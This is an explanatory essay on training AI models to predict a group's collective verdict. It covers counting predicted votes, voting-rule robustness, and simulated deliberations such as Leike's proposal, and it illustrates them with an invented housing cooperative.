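# Using models that predict a group's verdict as a stand-in for slow collective decisions

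## Why an AI that serves a group would predict the group's decisions

Groups that govern themselves use collective procedures, which are fixed ways of reaching a decision, such as a vote, a committee meeting or a citizens' assembly. The decision a group reaches when it actually runs the procedure is its verdict. Verdicts take time because somebody has to call the meeting, enough members have to come, and most of them will want to talk before they vote. But an AI system that works for the group may have to act dozens of times a day, often on questions the group has never discussed.

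One answer to slow collective decisions is to train a model to predict what the group would decide, and to let the system act on the prediction. The model's output is a predicted verdict if the system acts on it before, or without, the group running its own procedure. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) traces a version of this idea to César Hidalgo, who in 2018 proposed software agents that would let citizens take part in more decisions, and in finer detail, than elections allow. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) identifies human attention as the bottleneck, because an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions but participants must still read, write and return as the discussion continues.

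### A housing cooperative

A housing cooperative of 100 members might meet four times a year to decide how to run the building they own together. If an AI system settles about 50 residents' requests a day between meetings, it settles roughly 4,500 in the ninety days from one meeting to the next. If the members settled these themselves at two minutes each, the quarterly meeting would last 150 hours.

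Most of the 4,500 requests raise no question about what the members want. A resident asks how much she owes this month, or reports a dripping tap. But a few do, such as a request to keep a beehive on the roof, or a member's request to let her flat to a stranger for six weeks while she is in hospital. Even if only one request in fifty is like this, that is one a day and ninety by the next meeting. Discussing each for ten minutes would take fifteen hours.

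The cooperative is invented, though parts of it exist. *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a chatbot called Liv that is the first to answer maintenance requests at Park La Brea, a Los Angeles complex of more than 4,000 rented units. One tenant sent Liv a picture of a flooded hallway, and a repair crew arrived within an hour. When water came through his own ceiling and he urgently needed a person, Liv said it would transfer his call, but the line went dead. A landlord runs Park La Brea, so there are no group decisions to predict there. Associations of owners are a closer match. Kaloop (2026), a Florida company, advertises application forms for such associations that instantly approve requests meeting preset criteria. ManageCasa (2026) sells an assistant that helps managers and boards check residents' building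 plans against the association's documents, and cites a 2025 survey in which 71% of community managers said they used AI in their work. These sources are press releases, and the products they advertise check requests against rules rather than estimate how the owners would vote.

### Why written rules leave the problem in place

The members could sensibly spend their four meetings writing good rules and leave the system to match requests to them, but the cooperative would still have trouble when the rules conflict. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly the same advice about writing rules for AI systems in general. It argues that the people affected must settle more abstract principles beforehand, because a running system typically cannot stop for a complex collective decision. But it also counts handling conflicts between principles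 among the decisions that come up at runtime.

Suppose the members have voted for quiet after ten in the evening, and have also voted that the cooperative will accommodate illness. A member asks to run an oxygen machine at night, and his neighbour can hear it through the wall. The two rules support different answers, and nobody has ranked them. The members could rank them at the next meeting, but the ranking may look wrong in the next case, such as a treadmill that a doctor recommended. Vague words cause the same difficulty. If the rules allow "pets" and "reasonable alterations", someone has to decide whether a hive of bees is a pet and which alterations are reasonable. Tighter wording helps in the cases the drafters foresaw but tends to give silly results in others.

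Leike (2023), then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described this gap on a much larger scale in *A proposal for importing society's values*, an essay on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He argued that a public could democratically write a constitution for an AI system, a list of principles that developers use to train it, but could not judge every training example.

So somebody or something has to interpret the rules between meetings. The system could hold every doubtful request until the members next meet, but then the man with the oxygen machine would wait up to three months, which amounts to a refusal. It could instead pass doubtful requests to a manager or an elected board, as real cooperatives do. A conscientious manager would ask herself what the members would accept, which means predicting the group's verdict from memory. The proposal is to have a model make the same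 guess from records, faster and far more often.

### Votes, discussions and verdicts

The model could predict each member's vote. The modeler (the person or organisation that chooses the data, the model, the prompts and how to combine the results) collects past votes or survey answers from all 100 members, estimates how each would vote on the beehive, and adds up the estimates. Gudiño-Rosero and his co-authors used data of this kind from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between random pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained language models on some of these choices and had them predict the rest.

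Many such systems rely on persona agents, which are language models instructed to answer as a person who fits a given description. The description can be one line ("a retired nurse on the third floor who sleeps badly") or several pages long. If it comes from the records of one real, identifiable person, researchers often call the agent a digital twin.

Persona agents can also talk to one another to predict how a discussion would go, including who would object to the bees, who would propose a trial, and who would give way. Low and colleagues run a public website, Habermolt, that does something close to this. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join debates while the user is away. In a debate, it writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements for the group's position, and may add a statement of its own. The user can correct any of this afterwards. In an early result,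 opinions that the agents wrote from their notes alone resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 would mean identical), and in one debate 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. This doesn't prove that the agents misrepresented anyone, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and people do sometimes agree. But it is a worrying sign for the cooperative, where a forecast would have to capture how 100 rather different neighbours would argue.

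Or the modeler can skip the members altogether and predict the verdict directly. The training data would be the minutes of old meetings, with the request as input and "granted" or "refused" as output. Bachmann and colleagues offer a notation that makes the difference plain. They write an AI system as a function

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

where X is the input (here the request), each P is what one of the n people affected has said about his or her preferences, and Y is what the system does. A model that predicts votes has to fill in 100 separate Ps. A model trained only on minutes computes Y from X, and the members' preferences reach it only through the old verdicts.

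A model that does one of these tasks well may do another badly. Suppose the true vote on the beehive would be 70 to 30. A model that mistakes 20 supporters for opponents and 20 opponents for supporters is wrong about 40 members but still predicts the right verdict. If the true vote would be 51 to 49, a model that mistakes two supporters for opponents gets the verdict wrong, even if it is right about the other 98 members. A member who can look up her own predicted vote can also say that it is mistaken, whereas a prediction of only "granted" gives her no vote of her own to correct.

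### Which verdict to aim at

Even for a perfect predictor, someone must choose which verdict to predict, because the members might answer the same question differently under different conditions. If someone telephoned all 100 members tonight about the woman who wants to let her flat while she is in hospital, perhaps 60 would say no, because the last subtenant was noisy. If they met, heard her explain and agreed on a deposit, perhaps 65 would say yes. But perhaps nobody at the meeting knows that the building's insurance does not cover sublet flats. If they knew, most would refuse. The group's verdict now, its verdict after deliberating and its verdict if better informed are three separate targets, and in this example they are no, yes and no.

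An ordinary poll measures what a group thinks now. The usual way to find out what it would think after deliberation is a minipublic, a small group of citizens, usually picked by lot, who study a question, discuss it and recommend a decision. The cooperative could draw twelve members by lot and give them an evening to consider the file. But Leike estimated that a minipublic for a whole society would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take weeks or months.

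Several writers treat the answer people reach after deliberation as the one that counts. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, follow Thomas Hobbes, who described a person's will as their last inclination when deliberation ends and action begins. They define the will of humanity as everyone's final, deliberate preferences over possible futures. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx built DeliberationBench on a similar premise, to test whether chatbots influence people in an acceptable way. They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six language models. Their standard for acceptable influence was how opinions changed in four Deliberative Polls, in which organisers survey a sample of citizens before and after they learn about and debate the issues.

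The better-informed answer is harder to verify. A poll or a real meeting can check a prediction of either other target, but no meeting can confirm what the members would have said with full information, because they can easily be told about the insurance but not about everything that might bear on the matter. Leike's essay shows how similar the targets are. Its subtitle refers to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yet he aims at the values people hold at present, and would wait for them to change their minds before recording new deliberations. Whether a model can keep to that limit is in dispute, since it may still idealize, replacing what people want with what they would want under better conditions.

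### From many preferences to one decision

A cooperative with 100 predicted preferences still needs an aggregation rule to turn them into one decision. Konya and colleagues say that the will of humanity also requires such a rule, which they call an aggregation function, to get a single decision from many wills. They decline to say which function is right.

The best-known voting rule is majority vote, under which an option wins if more than half the voters choose it. If 51 of the 100 members vote for the beehive and 49 vote against, the beehive is approved. The Borda count uses each voter's full ranking of the options. With three options, each voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none, and the option with the most points wins.

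Suppose the options are to allow the beehive, to allow it for one trial season, or to refuse it. Fifty-one members like bees and rank the options in that order. The other 49 would accept a trial but prefer no hive to a permanent one, so they rank the options trial, refuse, allow.

| Option | Members who rank it first | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 51 | 51 × 2 + 49 × 0 = 102 |
| Trial season | 49 | 51 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 149 |
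| Refuse | 0 | 51 × 0 + 49 × 1 = 49 |

Majority vote gives the hive a permanent place, while the Borda count gives it a one-season trial. Bachmann and colleagues include the majority criterion among their tests for AI systems. It says that an option ranked first by a strict majority should win, and the Borda count fails it here. A defender of the Borda count would point out that nobody ranks the trial last. Both rules use the same preferences, so even a perfect model of all 100 members would not settle the choice.

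If the cooperative's statutes prescribe a decision rule, a predictor should copy it. If they don't, leaving the choice of rule to the predictor can cause trouble. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) reports experiments with language models that recommend one option to a group. When the researchers named the rule, every model found the right winner in every trial. When the models chose the rule, Claude and Qwen moved towards the option with the highest total score for the group, while GPT moved away from it in one experiment and hardly moved in the other. A cooperative that switched to another supplier's model might therefore get a different beehive policy.

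### Four positions

Supporters of virtual democracy would learn a model of each member's preferences, predict each vote on the new question and count the predicted votes. Leike would rather simulate the deliberation by having copies of a language model play different people and argue the question out. He proposes this as a cheap approximation to real minipublics, with humans still involved in the important decisions. Others want prediction only inside a process that people still judge. For instance, *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (2026) recommends simulated deliberations for training facilitators and for urgent policy advice, to support human judgement, not replace it. The remaining view is that a predicted decision has no authority, however accurate it is. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) provides a basis for this view by arguing that democracy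 has functions that language models cannot serve even in principle.

The four camps disagree partly about facts, especially how accurately models predict votes, discussions and verdicts. They also disagree about whether models end up predicting what somebody thinks people ought to want instead of what they do want, and whether the modeler, who picks the data and the rule, ends up making the decision. All four camps need to explain when the system must stop predicting and ask the members.

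## The case for counting predicted votes

Virtual democracy still decides by vote, but tries to save voters' time by counting the votes that models predict for them. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) present this as second best. They would ideally consult the voters on every decision, but they use models as a proxy to automate the decisions.

Between meetings, the housing cooperative's alternative to counting predicted votes is for the manager to guess what the members would accept. Counting predicted votes gives a member who never comes to meetings the same weight as one who telephones the manager twice a week. It also gives each member a predicted vote of her own that she can correct, which the manager's guess does not. And nobody has to work out the right answer to a hard question, only what the members would say. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and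 colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, add that predicted votes combine well with written principles, because the system can fall back on the vote in cases the principles don't cover. So the members could keep their rules on quiet and on illness, and use predicted votes only where the two conflict, as they do over the oxygen machine.

### From pairwise choices to a decision

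Noothigattu and colleagues worked out the method for an extreme case, in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it will hit one of two groups of people. They first ask each voter to compare a few dozen pairs of alternatives. Each alternative is a list of numbers, or features. In the cooperative, a request could have one number for how loud it is, one for how many weeks it lasts, one for how many strangers it brings into the building, and a 1 or a 0 for whether there is a medical reason. A member sees two invented requests and says which she would rather grant.

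Software then fits a model to each voter's answers. The model is a list of weights, one per feature. The value of an alternative x to voter i is the weighted sum βᵢ · x plus some random noise, because people are not perfectly consistent. The probability that voter i prefers x to z is then

P(x over z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a member likes two requests equally, the difference is 0 and the probability is 50%. If one is ahead by 1, the probability is about 84%, and if it is ahead by 2, about 98%. The software picks the weights that make the voter's recorded answers most probable.

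The third step averages all the voters' weights into a single list, β̄ = (β₁ + … + β_N) / N, because a car without brakes must act within a split second and cannot run a million models in that time.

Finally, when a new set of alternatives comes up, the system applies a voting rule to the averaged model. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of rule hardly matters. The alternative with the highest score β̄ · x comes first, or ties for first, under any rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, and under which an alternative never loses by gaining support. The Borda count meets these conditions, and so does plurality, under which the alternative with the most first places wins. The car therefore only has to compute one score per alternative and take the highest.

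In the beehive example, majority vote and the Borda count gave different answers for the same 100 members. The rules agree here because the members' values are averaged before any vote takes place. Suppose the fitted models give the 51 bee-lovers a value of 2 for allowing a permanent hive, 1 for a trial season and 0 for refusing the hive, and give the other 49 members values of 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 1.02, 1.49 and 0.49. The trial wins under every one of these rules, although 51 real members put the permanent hive first.

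In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat averaging the models and letting them vote as different methods, and show that a plain average can also be severely majoritarian. A cooperative with only 100 members doesn't need to average, because it can wait a few seconds for all 100 models to vote individually.

### How many answers each member must give

To find out how much data the method needs, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters whose true weights they knew. They generated pairwise choices from these voters, fitted models to the choices, and checked how often the fitted models produced the same Borda winner as the true weights. They started with 20 voters, 10 features and five alternatives, then varied one number at a time.

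| Set-up | Right winner after 30 comparisons per voter | After 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

This is encouraging for the cooperative. At fifteen seconds a question, 100 comparisons would take each member 25 minutes, once. But these are best-case figures, because the invented voters follow exactly the equation that the software fits. A real member might tolerate noise or strangers but not both at once, and a weighted sum of those features cannot represent that preference.

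The researchers also applied the method to real answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a car with failed brakes should spare. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people to fit a model to each person, then averaged the models. On 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same alternative as a Borda count over the individual models 98.2% of the time with two alternatives and 95.1% of the time with ten.

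These percentages compare one set of predictions with another, so they measure only how much the averaging lost, not how accurately the models predict the voters. The researchers could not check the predictions against a real decision because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have chosen together. The individual models were probably poor, since each had to weigh 23 features using one person's answers to about 14 questions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), which uses the same website's data, judges models built on 13 comparisons per person to have low accuracy and uses one model per country as a voter instead. Noothigattu and colleagues point to a remedy in later work, which assumes that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. Each model then also draws on other people's answers, which raises accuracy but probably makes the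 models' mistakes more alike.

### Which voting rules withstand wrong predictions

Once the models vote one by one, the choice of voting rule matters again. Because the models make mistakes, Kahng and colleagues look for rules that are likely to give the same result on the predicted preferences as on the true ones.

They describe the mistakes with a formula known as the Mallows model. If a voter's true ranking of the options is σ*, the probability that the software predicts the ranking σ is

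P(σ) = φ^d / Z

where d is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings put in a different order, φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Predictions are nearly perfect when φ is close to 0 and random when it is 1. Under this formula the software often swaps two options that stand next to each other in the voter's ranking, and seldom swaps her first choice with her last. For neighbouring options the chance of a swap is φ / (1 + φ), so a φ of 0.25 means one swap in five.

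Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda count withstands such mistakes. If one option's average Borda score is far enough above another's, the chance that the predicted count puts them in the wrong order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. When the voters' true rankings clustered around a single order, the Borda count never reversed a pair when φ was 0.3 or less, and with noisier predictions the error rate fell quickly as the gap between two options widened.

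They then prove the opposite for a large family of rules based on pairwise majorities. These rules compare every two options by which one most voters prefer, and if the results form a consistent order, that order is the outcome. Suppose the cooperative's 100 members rank eight possible uses for the roof. Fifty-five put bees first and a garden second, while the other 45 put the garden first and bees last. Bees beat the garden by 55 votes to 45. If the software swaps neighbouring options one time in five, it will wrongly predict that about 11 of the 55 prefer the garden. It will hardly ever make the reverse mistake about the other 45, because they rank the two options so far apart. The predicted vote is therefore about 44 for bees and 56 for the garden, and a larger membership would make this wrong result more certain.

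With eight options, a first place is worth seven Borda points, so on the true rankings bees get 55 × 7 = 385 points and the garden gets 55 × 6 + 45 × 7 = 645. The garden leads by 260 points, so it still beats bees if the predicted rankings swap a few adjacent options.

But the Borda count is safe in this example only because it picks the garden whether the predictions are right or wrong. If the cooperative's statutes require a majority vote between the leading options, the members' verdict is bees, and a predictor that uses the Borda count will reliably get it wrong. Kahng and colleagues caution that their two results are not directly comparable, since the two kinds of rule measure an option's lead differently. Their theorem is a good reason to adopt the Borda count if a group has no rule yet, but a much weaker reason to replace an existing one.

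Developers can also end up using a Borda count without choosing it. They commonly train language models by pooling many people's comparisons of answers and fitting one scoring model to the pool. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that, with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, the resulting scores rank the answers exactly as a Borda count would. So one can read the standard method as a vote that favours broadly acceptable answers over those some people strongly want. But when comparisons are pooled, no member of the group has a model of her own to inspect.

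### Food rescue in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has given virtual democracy a serious trial. Its volunteers drive donated food to organisations such as food pantries and housing authorities. Whenever a donation comes in, somebody has to choose among hundreds of possible recipients. A nearby recipient saves the volunteer a long drive, but always choosing the nearest would leave some recipients short. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe the year they spent designing an algorithm for this choice with the charity's donors, recipients, volunteers and staff.

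A few dozen of these people served as voters. Each answered roughly 100 questions, choosing between two recipients described by seven features, including the distance from the donor and the date of the recipient's last donation. The fitted models predicted such choices with about 90% accuracy. When food arrives, each voter's model ranks all possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The system explains each recommendation by showing the recipient's average position in each of the four groups' predicted rankings and the features on which the recipient stands out. The participants decided how much weight each group would have.

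The participants said they felt confident the models represented their beliefs, and they saw the algorithm as fair. On historical data, it distributed donations more equitably than the human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions.

These results count in favour of the method, though Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm with the dispatchers, not with what the voters would have decided if they had met over each donation. They also found that how they built a person's model may influence the beliefs that person expresses. The system makes recommendations to the charity's staff, so people stay involved in the decision. The charity's problem suits the method unusually well, because every donation requires the same kind of decision and the voters know the work.

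### When errors cancel and when they add up

The strongest statistical argument for counting predicted votes is that many poor predictions of individual votes can combine into a good prediction of the outcome. Suppose 60 of the cooperative's 100 members would let a neighbour keep the treadmill his doctor recommended. The models predict each vote with only 70% accuracy, and their errors are independent, so a mistake about one member doesn't change the chance of a mistake about another. On average, they will correctly predict the votes of 42 of the 60 supporters (60 × 0.7) and wrongly count 12 of the 40 opponents as supporters (40 × 0.3), for an expected count of 54. The actual count has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, and exceeds 50 about 78% of the time. With 10,000 members and the same proportions, the expected count is 5,400 and the standard deviation only 46,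 so the predicted majority is almost always right.

In general, if a share s of the members supports a proposal and the models have accuracy a, the expected share of predicted votes in favour is

½ + (2a − 1)(s − ½)

If the models are 70% accurate, 2a − 1 is 0.4, so a real lead of ten points over one half shrinks to four points in the predicted votes. The lead does not reverse as long as the models do better than chance. The table gives the probability that the predicted majority is right.

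| True support | Accuracy per vote | 100 members | 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 90% | over 99% | over 99.9% |
| 52% | 70% | 53% | 96% |
| 52% | 90% | 64% | over 99.9% |

Mediocre models could therefore be good enough for an electorate, but a cooperative of 100 members needs good ones, and even those will often be wrong on close questions.

All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the old records contain no request with a medical reason, and the software has learned only that the members dislike noise. It mistakes 30 of the 60 supporters for opponents and gets all 40 opponents right. It is still right about 70 of the 100 members, but it counts only 30 votes for the treadmill, and the neighbour loses. In a group of 10,000 it would count 3,000 votes instead of 6,000, so adding members would not correct the result.

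The proof that the Borda count withstands errors has the same weak point. Kahng and colleagues multiply together the probabilities of errors about different voters, which is valid only if those errors are independent. Noothigattu and colleagues likewise believe that much of the noise from careless or badly informed answers cancels out when they combine the models, but it won't if carelessness tends to push people's answers in the same direction. Shared errors arise easily. For example, if the seven features at 412 Food Rescue leave out something that the voters care about, every voter's model will lack it.

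### Voting avatars and language models

A fixed list of features works for food donations, but a cooperative gets requests on subjects as different as bees and oxygen machines. A model that could read each request as written would not need such a list. Before such models were widely available, Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, proposed "voting avatars", software agents that would debate and vote on behalf of each citizen. He was concerned about low turnout. When Madrid invited its citizens to vote online on plans for one of its main squares, only 8% of those eligible did.

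Grandi explains the idea with a story about a woman named Sylvia. She receives the political agenda every morning and ignores it on most days, because her avatar has already prepared her votes. It has learned from the votes she casts herself each month, her emails and her conversations with it. One evening she notices that it is set to vote against extra visas for refugees from the Mars colonies, based on dubious sources she had looked at out of curiosity. She clears up the misunderstanding in a five-minute conversation with the avatar. She catches the error only because she happens to look, though the avatar is meant to make looking unnecessary most of the time. Grandi recommends starting with more modest tools, such as ones that help voters form an opinion. He lists vote buying, data protection and the legal status of an avatar's vote among the unsolved problems.

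Six years later he helped to test part of the idea in the Brazilian experiment with language models, reported in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024). Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo collected 8,719 choices between policies from 267 volunteers. They trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, together with details such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same details. LLaMA-2, a small open model from Meta, was right 76.68% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, and Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B about 69%. BERT, an older model, was right 50.83% of the time, no better than guessing. The first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's 2026 thesis presents the same experiment and figures, so it is not a second test. The models are now several generations old.

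The researchers compared the models' accuracy of about 70% with that of a simple rule: people on the left always choose policies from Lula's programme, and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The language models were more accurate than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule doesn't apply, so their predictions reflected more than party loyalty.

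Predictions about the whole group improved even more when only a few people had answered. The answers of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30% of the variation in how popular the 67 policies were with all 267. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. The benefit was much smaller once the researchers had real answers from a quarter of the group. This suggests that a cooperative has less to gain from a model if it can persuade most of its members to answer for themselves.

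In the main test, the models received only personal details about each person, and none of that person's choices. Virtual democracy, by contrast, models each member's preferences from that member's own answers. In a further test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers predicted people's new choices using their earlier ones, which improved the estimates of the group's preferences more than personal details alone had. The cooperative could collect such answers from everyone, so the 70% figures may understate what it could achieve.

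Gudiño and colleagues also distinguish augmented democracy, in which each citizen would have and control their own agent, from a single AI politician that claims to represent everyone. Voters have shown little interest in such politicians. An "AI Mayor" that ran in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. The researchers conclude, however, that language models are not ready for a full system of augmented democracy.

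In their data, the models' errors were spread unevenly, which is a reason for caution. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. Researchers who tested language models on opinion surveys also found differences between groups, though not always in the same direction. Before training, the models also always chose whichever policy was listed first. If 100 persona agents did this in the cooperative, they would vote unanimously for the first option on the ballot, and swapping the options would reverse the result. Training reduced the problem, but in some cases a model still chose the same policy in both orders less than 70% of the time.

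One remedy would be to take the majority prediction of several models. Gudiño and colleagues tried this with their six models, and it worked no better than using a single one. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the majority should have done better than the individual models. They probably tended to be wrong about the same people, in which case a cooperative that bought predictions from six suppliers would be less protected against errors than the number of suppliers suggests.

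## The case for simulating the deliberation

Counting predicted votes makes most sense when members already know what they want. If members would refuse over the telephone to let a woman rent out her flat while she is in hospital, but would consent after meeting her, a model fitted to survey answers would probably predict the refusal. To predict the consent, the modeler has to forecast what the members would say to one another and who would change their minds. A simulated deliberation attempts this by having copies of a language model each play a different member, and uses the outcome of their discussion as the prediction.

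Leike published a plan for simulating deliberation in March 2023, as a personal idea, not OpenAI policy. He was thinking of chatbots, which have to respond somehow when a user wants a racist joke or asks about abortion. He also expected later systems to help decide which research to pursue and which drugs are safe enough to approve. Well-informed people disagree about such questions because they care about different things. At the time, OpenAI's employees wrote the rules on what its models could say, and often disagreed about the details. He feared that without a better process, commercial incentives would determine the answers.

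### Millions of small decisions

Leike would keep real minipublics and other democratic institutions for important decisions and simulate only the small ones, which are far too numerous for those institutions to handle. At $200,000 per minipublic, the low end of his estimate, a million questions would cost $200 billion. He also wants a preliminary answer to a new question within minutes.

Simulated discussion is cheap by comparison. Leike calculated that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an inexpensive OpenAI model of the time, produced text about 200 times more cheaply than the fastest typists paid the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. At that rate, the text such a typist produces in an hour would cost less than four cents. He expected hard questions to cost more because they need longer discussions.

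The cooperative has the same problem on a small scale. It gets about one doubtful request a day. If twelve members drawn by lot spent an evening on each, there would be a meeting every night. Each member of the cooperative would attend about eleven meetings a quarter, and few would stay for long.

### From recorded discussions to simulated ones

The first step is to collect questions that depend on values. Leike would pay people to search chatbot conversations for politically or culturally sensitive topics, cases that the developer's rules don't clearly cover, and default behaviour that some users might object to. They would leave out mathematics and plain questions of fact.

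Next, people from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions while the developer records them. An AI assistant looks up information, answers factual questions and writes a neutral, Wikipedia-style summary of the arguments. Another can act as an impartial facilitator who helps the participants understand one another. Leike's principle is for AI to do as much of the mental work as possible and for people to supply the values. Each participant also writes a page or two about what shaped their views, such as their upbringing, politics, moral convictions and experiences. Leike prefers this to a list of demographic traits because people who share an age, sex and income often disagree.

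The developer then trains an existing language model further on the recordings, which is called fine-tuning. The model learns to produce what a participant said next, given that participant's written background and the discussion so far. When a new question comes up, the developer runs several copies of the model, each with a different background, and lets them deliberate with the same tools the people had.

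Leike considers three aggregation rules for turning the discussion into an answer. The copies could talk until they reach a compromise, though he doubts that every question has one. They could read the whole discussion and then rank the options in an ordinary vote, which tends to do little for a minority with strong views. Or they could use quadratic voting, in which each voter has a budget of credits and casting n votes on one question takes n² credits. Suppose nine of twelve simulated members mildly dislike the noise of the oxygen machine and use one credit each to cast one vote against it. The other three have sick relatives and use 16 credits each to cast four votes for it. The machine wins 12 to 9, whereas it would have lost an ordinary vote 9 to 3. This system invites a black market in votes among real voters, but simulated voters cannot trade unless the developer lets them.

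The assistant's research may change the verdict the simulation predicts. In the hospital case, a good assistant would read the building's insurance policy and tell the simulated members that it does not cover sublets. They would then refuse a request that the real members, without such an assistant, would have granted. So the cooperative would have to decide whether to predict the meetings it holds or better-prepared ones.

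### Three measures of success

Leike proposes three ways to check the fine-tuned model. The easiest is its validation loss, which measures how well it predicts the words of recorded discussions that the developer kept out of the training data. For a transcript of T words, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, b)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word wₜ that actually came next, and b is the speaker's written background. A lower loss means better predictions. But most words in a discussion have little to do with values. If a member says "I could live with a trial season" and the model expected "a trial would be fine by me", the loss goes up although the model understood her perfectly. Leike doesn't find this measure very informative.

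The participants could also score how well the model represents their values and how they deliberate. These scores would show whether people feel represented, but they would give less evidence about the verdict, since twelve people could each approve of their own imitation even if the imitations together reached a decision the real group would have rejected.

The measure closest to what Leike wants is how often simulated and real minipublics reach the same decisions. It is also the most expensive, because it requires running real minipublics. Ten comparisons at $200,000 each would cost $2 million, and the developer would still learn fairly little. If eight of the ten agreed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement would run from about 44% to 97%. A cooperative could make such comparisons in a dozen evenings for almost no money. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated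 Deliberation* (2026) describes a test of this kind, with agents built from the records of a South Korean deliberative poll.

Leike wants developers to keep comparing some results with real deliberations after the system is running. He notes that this works only if the simulated backgrounds belong to real people who could hold the same discussion. He also claims as an advantage that the system can include people who would never turn up to a minipublic, or even combinations of traits that no living person has. The need for real comparisons limits that advantage, because nobody can check what a person who doesn't exist would have said.

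### A button to contest an answer

As an example, Leike imagines a button beside each of ChatGPT's answers that lets the user contest it. Pressing the button starts a simulated minipublic that discusses whether the answer was appropriate. The user can read the full discussion on a separate page, or join in. If the minipublic disagrees with ChatGPT, the case can go to human reviewers and then be used to train the model. The user can also have the discussion deleted for privacy.

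Here the prediction works as an appeal, so ChatGPT answers as usual and the simulation runs only when somebody objects. Leike hopes this would let anyone challenge a decision without giving extra weight to the people who complain most, because the same mix of simulated participants hears every complaint. In the cooperative, a man who was refused permission to run his oxygen machine at night could press the button and, a few minutes later, read why twelve simulated neighbours agreed or disagreed with the refusal.

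But the person an answer harms may not see it. If the system had allowed the machine, the neighbour on the other side of the wall might have first learned of the decision when the noise woke her. The cooperative would have to notify her and give her a button too.

### The drawbacks he concedes

Leike considers it a serious drawback of his plan that people don't actually take part. Anyone might be drawn by lot for a real minipublic, but in the simulation most people have no direct influence, while the few whose discussions trained the model have a great deal. A citizen can describe her own background and check whether adding a simulated copy of herself changes the result, but she has to trust technology that most people don't understand. Leike also sees a warning sign in using technology to solve a social problem that technology created.

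Leike also concedes that much depends on the aggregation rule, and that the simulation may reproduce existing power structures. He suggests rerunning it with other rules and participants to see whether the answer changes. If the hospital request succeeds in 19 of 20 runs with different sets of twelve members, the choice of members hardly matters, but if it succeeds in only 11, the result is close to a coin toss. This test cannot detect a mistake that all the copies share. The copies come from one language model, and Leike expects such models to carry over stereotypes from their training data. If the model always portrays retired people as objecting to strangers in the building, every retired member will object in every run.

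When a simulated minipublic makes a bad decision, people can read the discussion and find out where it went wrong, but Leike admits they will have nobody to blame. They can only repair the system, change its data or adjust its settings. He may concede too much. If a cooperative's board chose to install the system and can switch it off, the members could reasonably hold the board responsible, as they would if it had hired a careless manager.

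A democratic process can also give a silly result. Leike's example is Boaty McBoatface, which won a 2016 public poll to name a British research ship. A faithful simulation of that poll would presumably have picked the same name.

The most fundamental objection to the method is technical. Deliberation matters because people learn and change their minds, and Leike thought the models of early 2023 could not yet match people at this in a serious discussion of a hard subject. Those models are now several generations old. If the simulated participants' opinions never change, the simulation only counts their first opinions. Leike expected more data and larger models to reduce the errors, but thought the simulation might always do worse on unfamiliar questions and very unusual views. He warned against relying on it too much for important decisions. Still, he judged it far more open than what most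 technology companies were doing, which he admitted was a low standard.

### An earlier attempt to predict considered judgments

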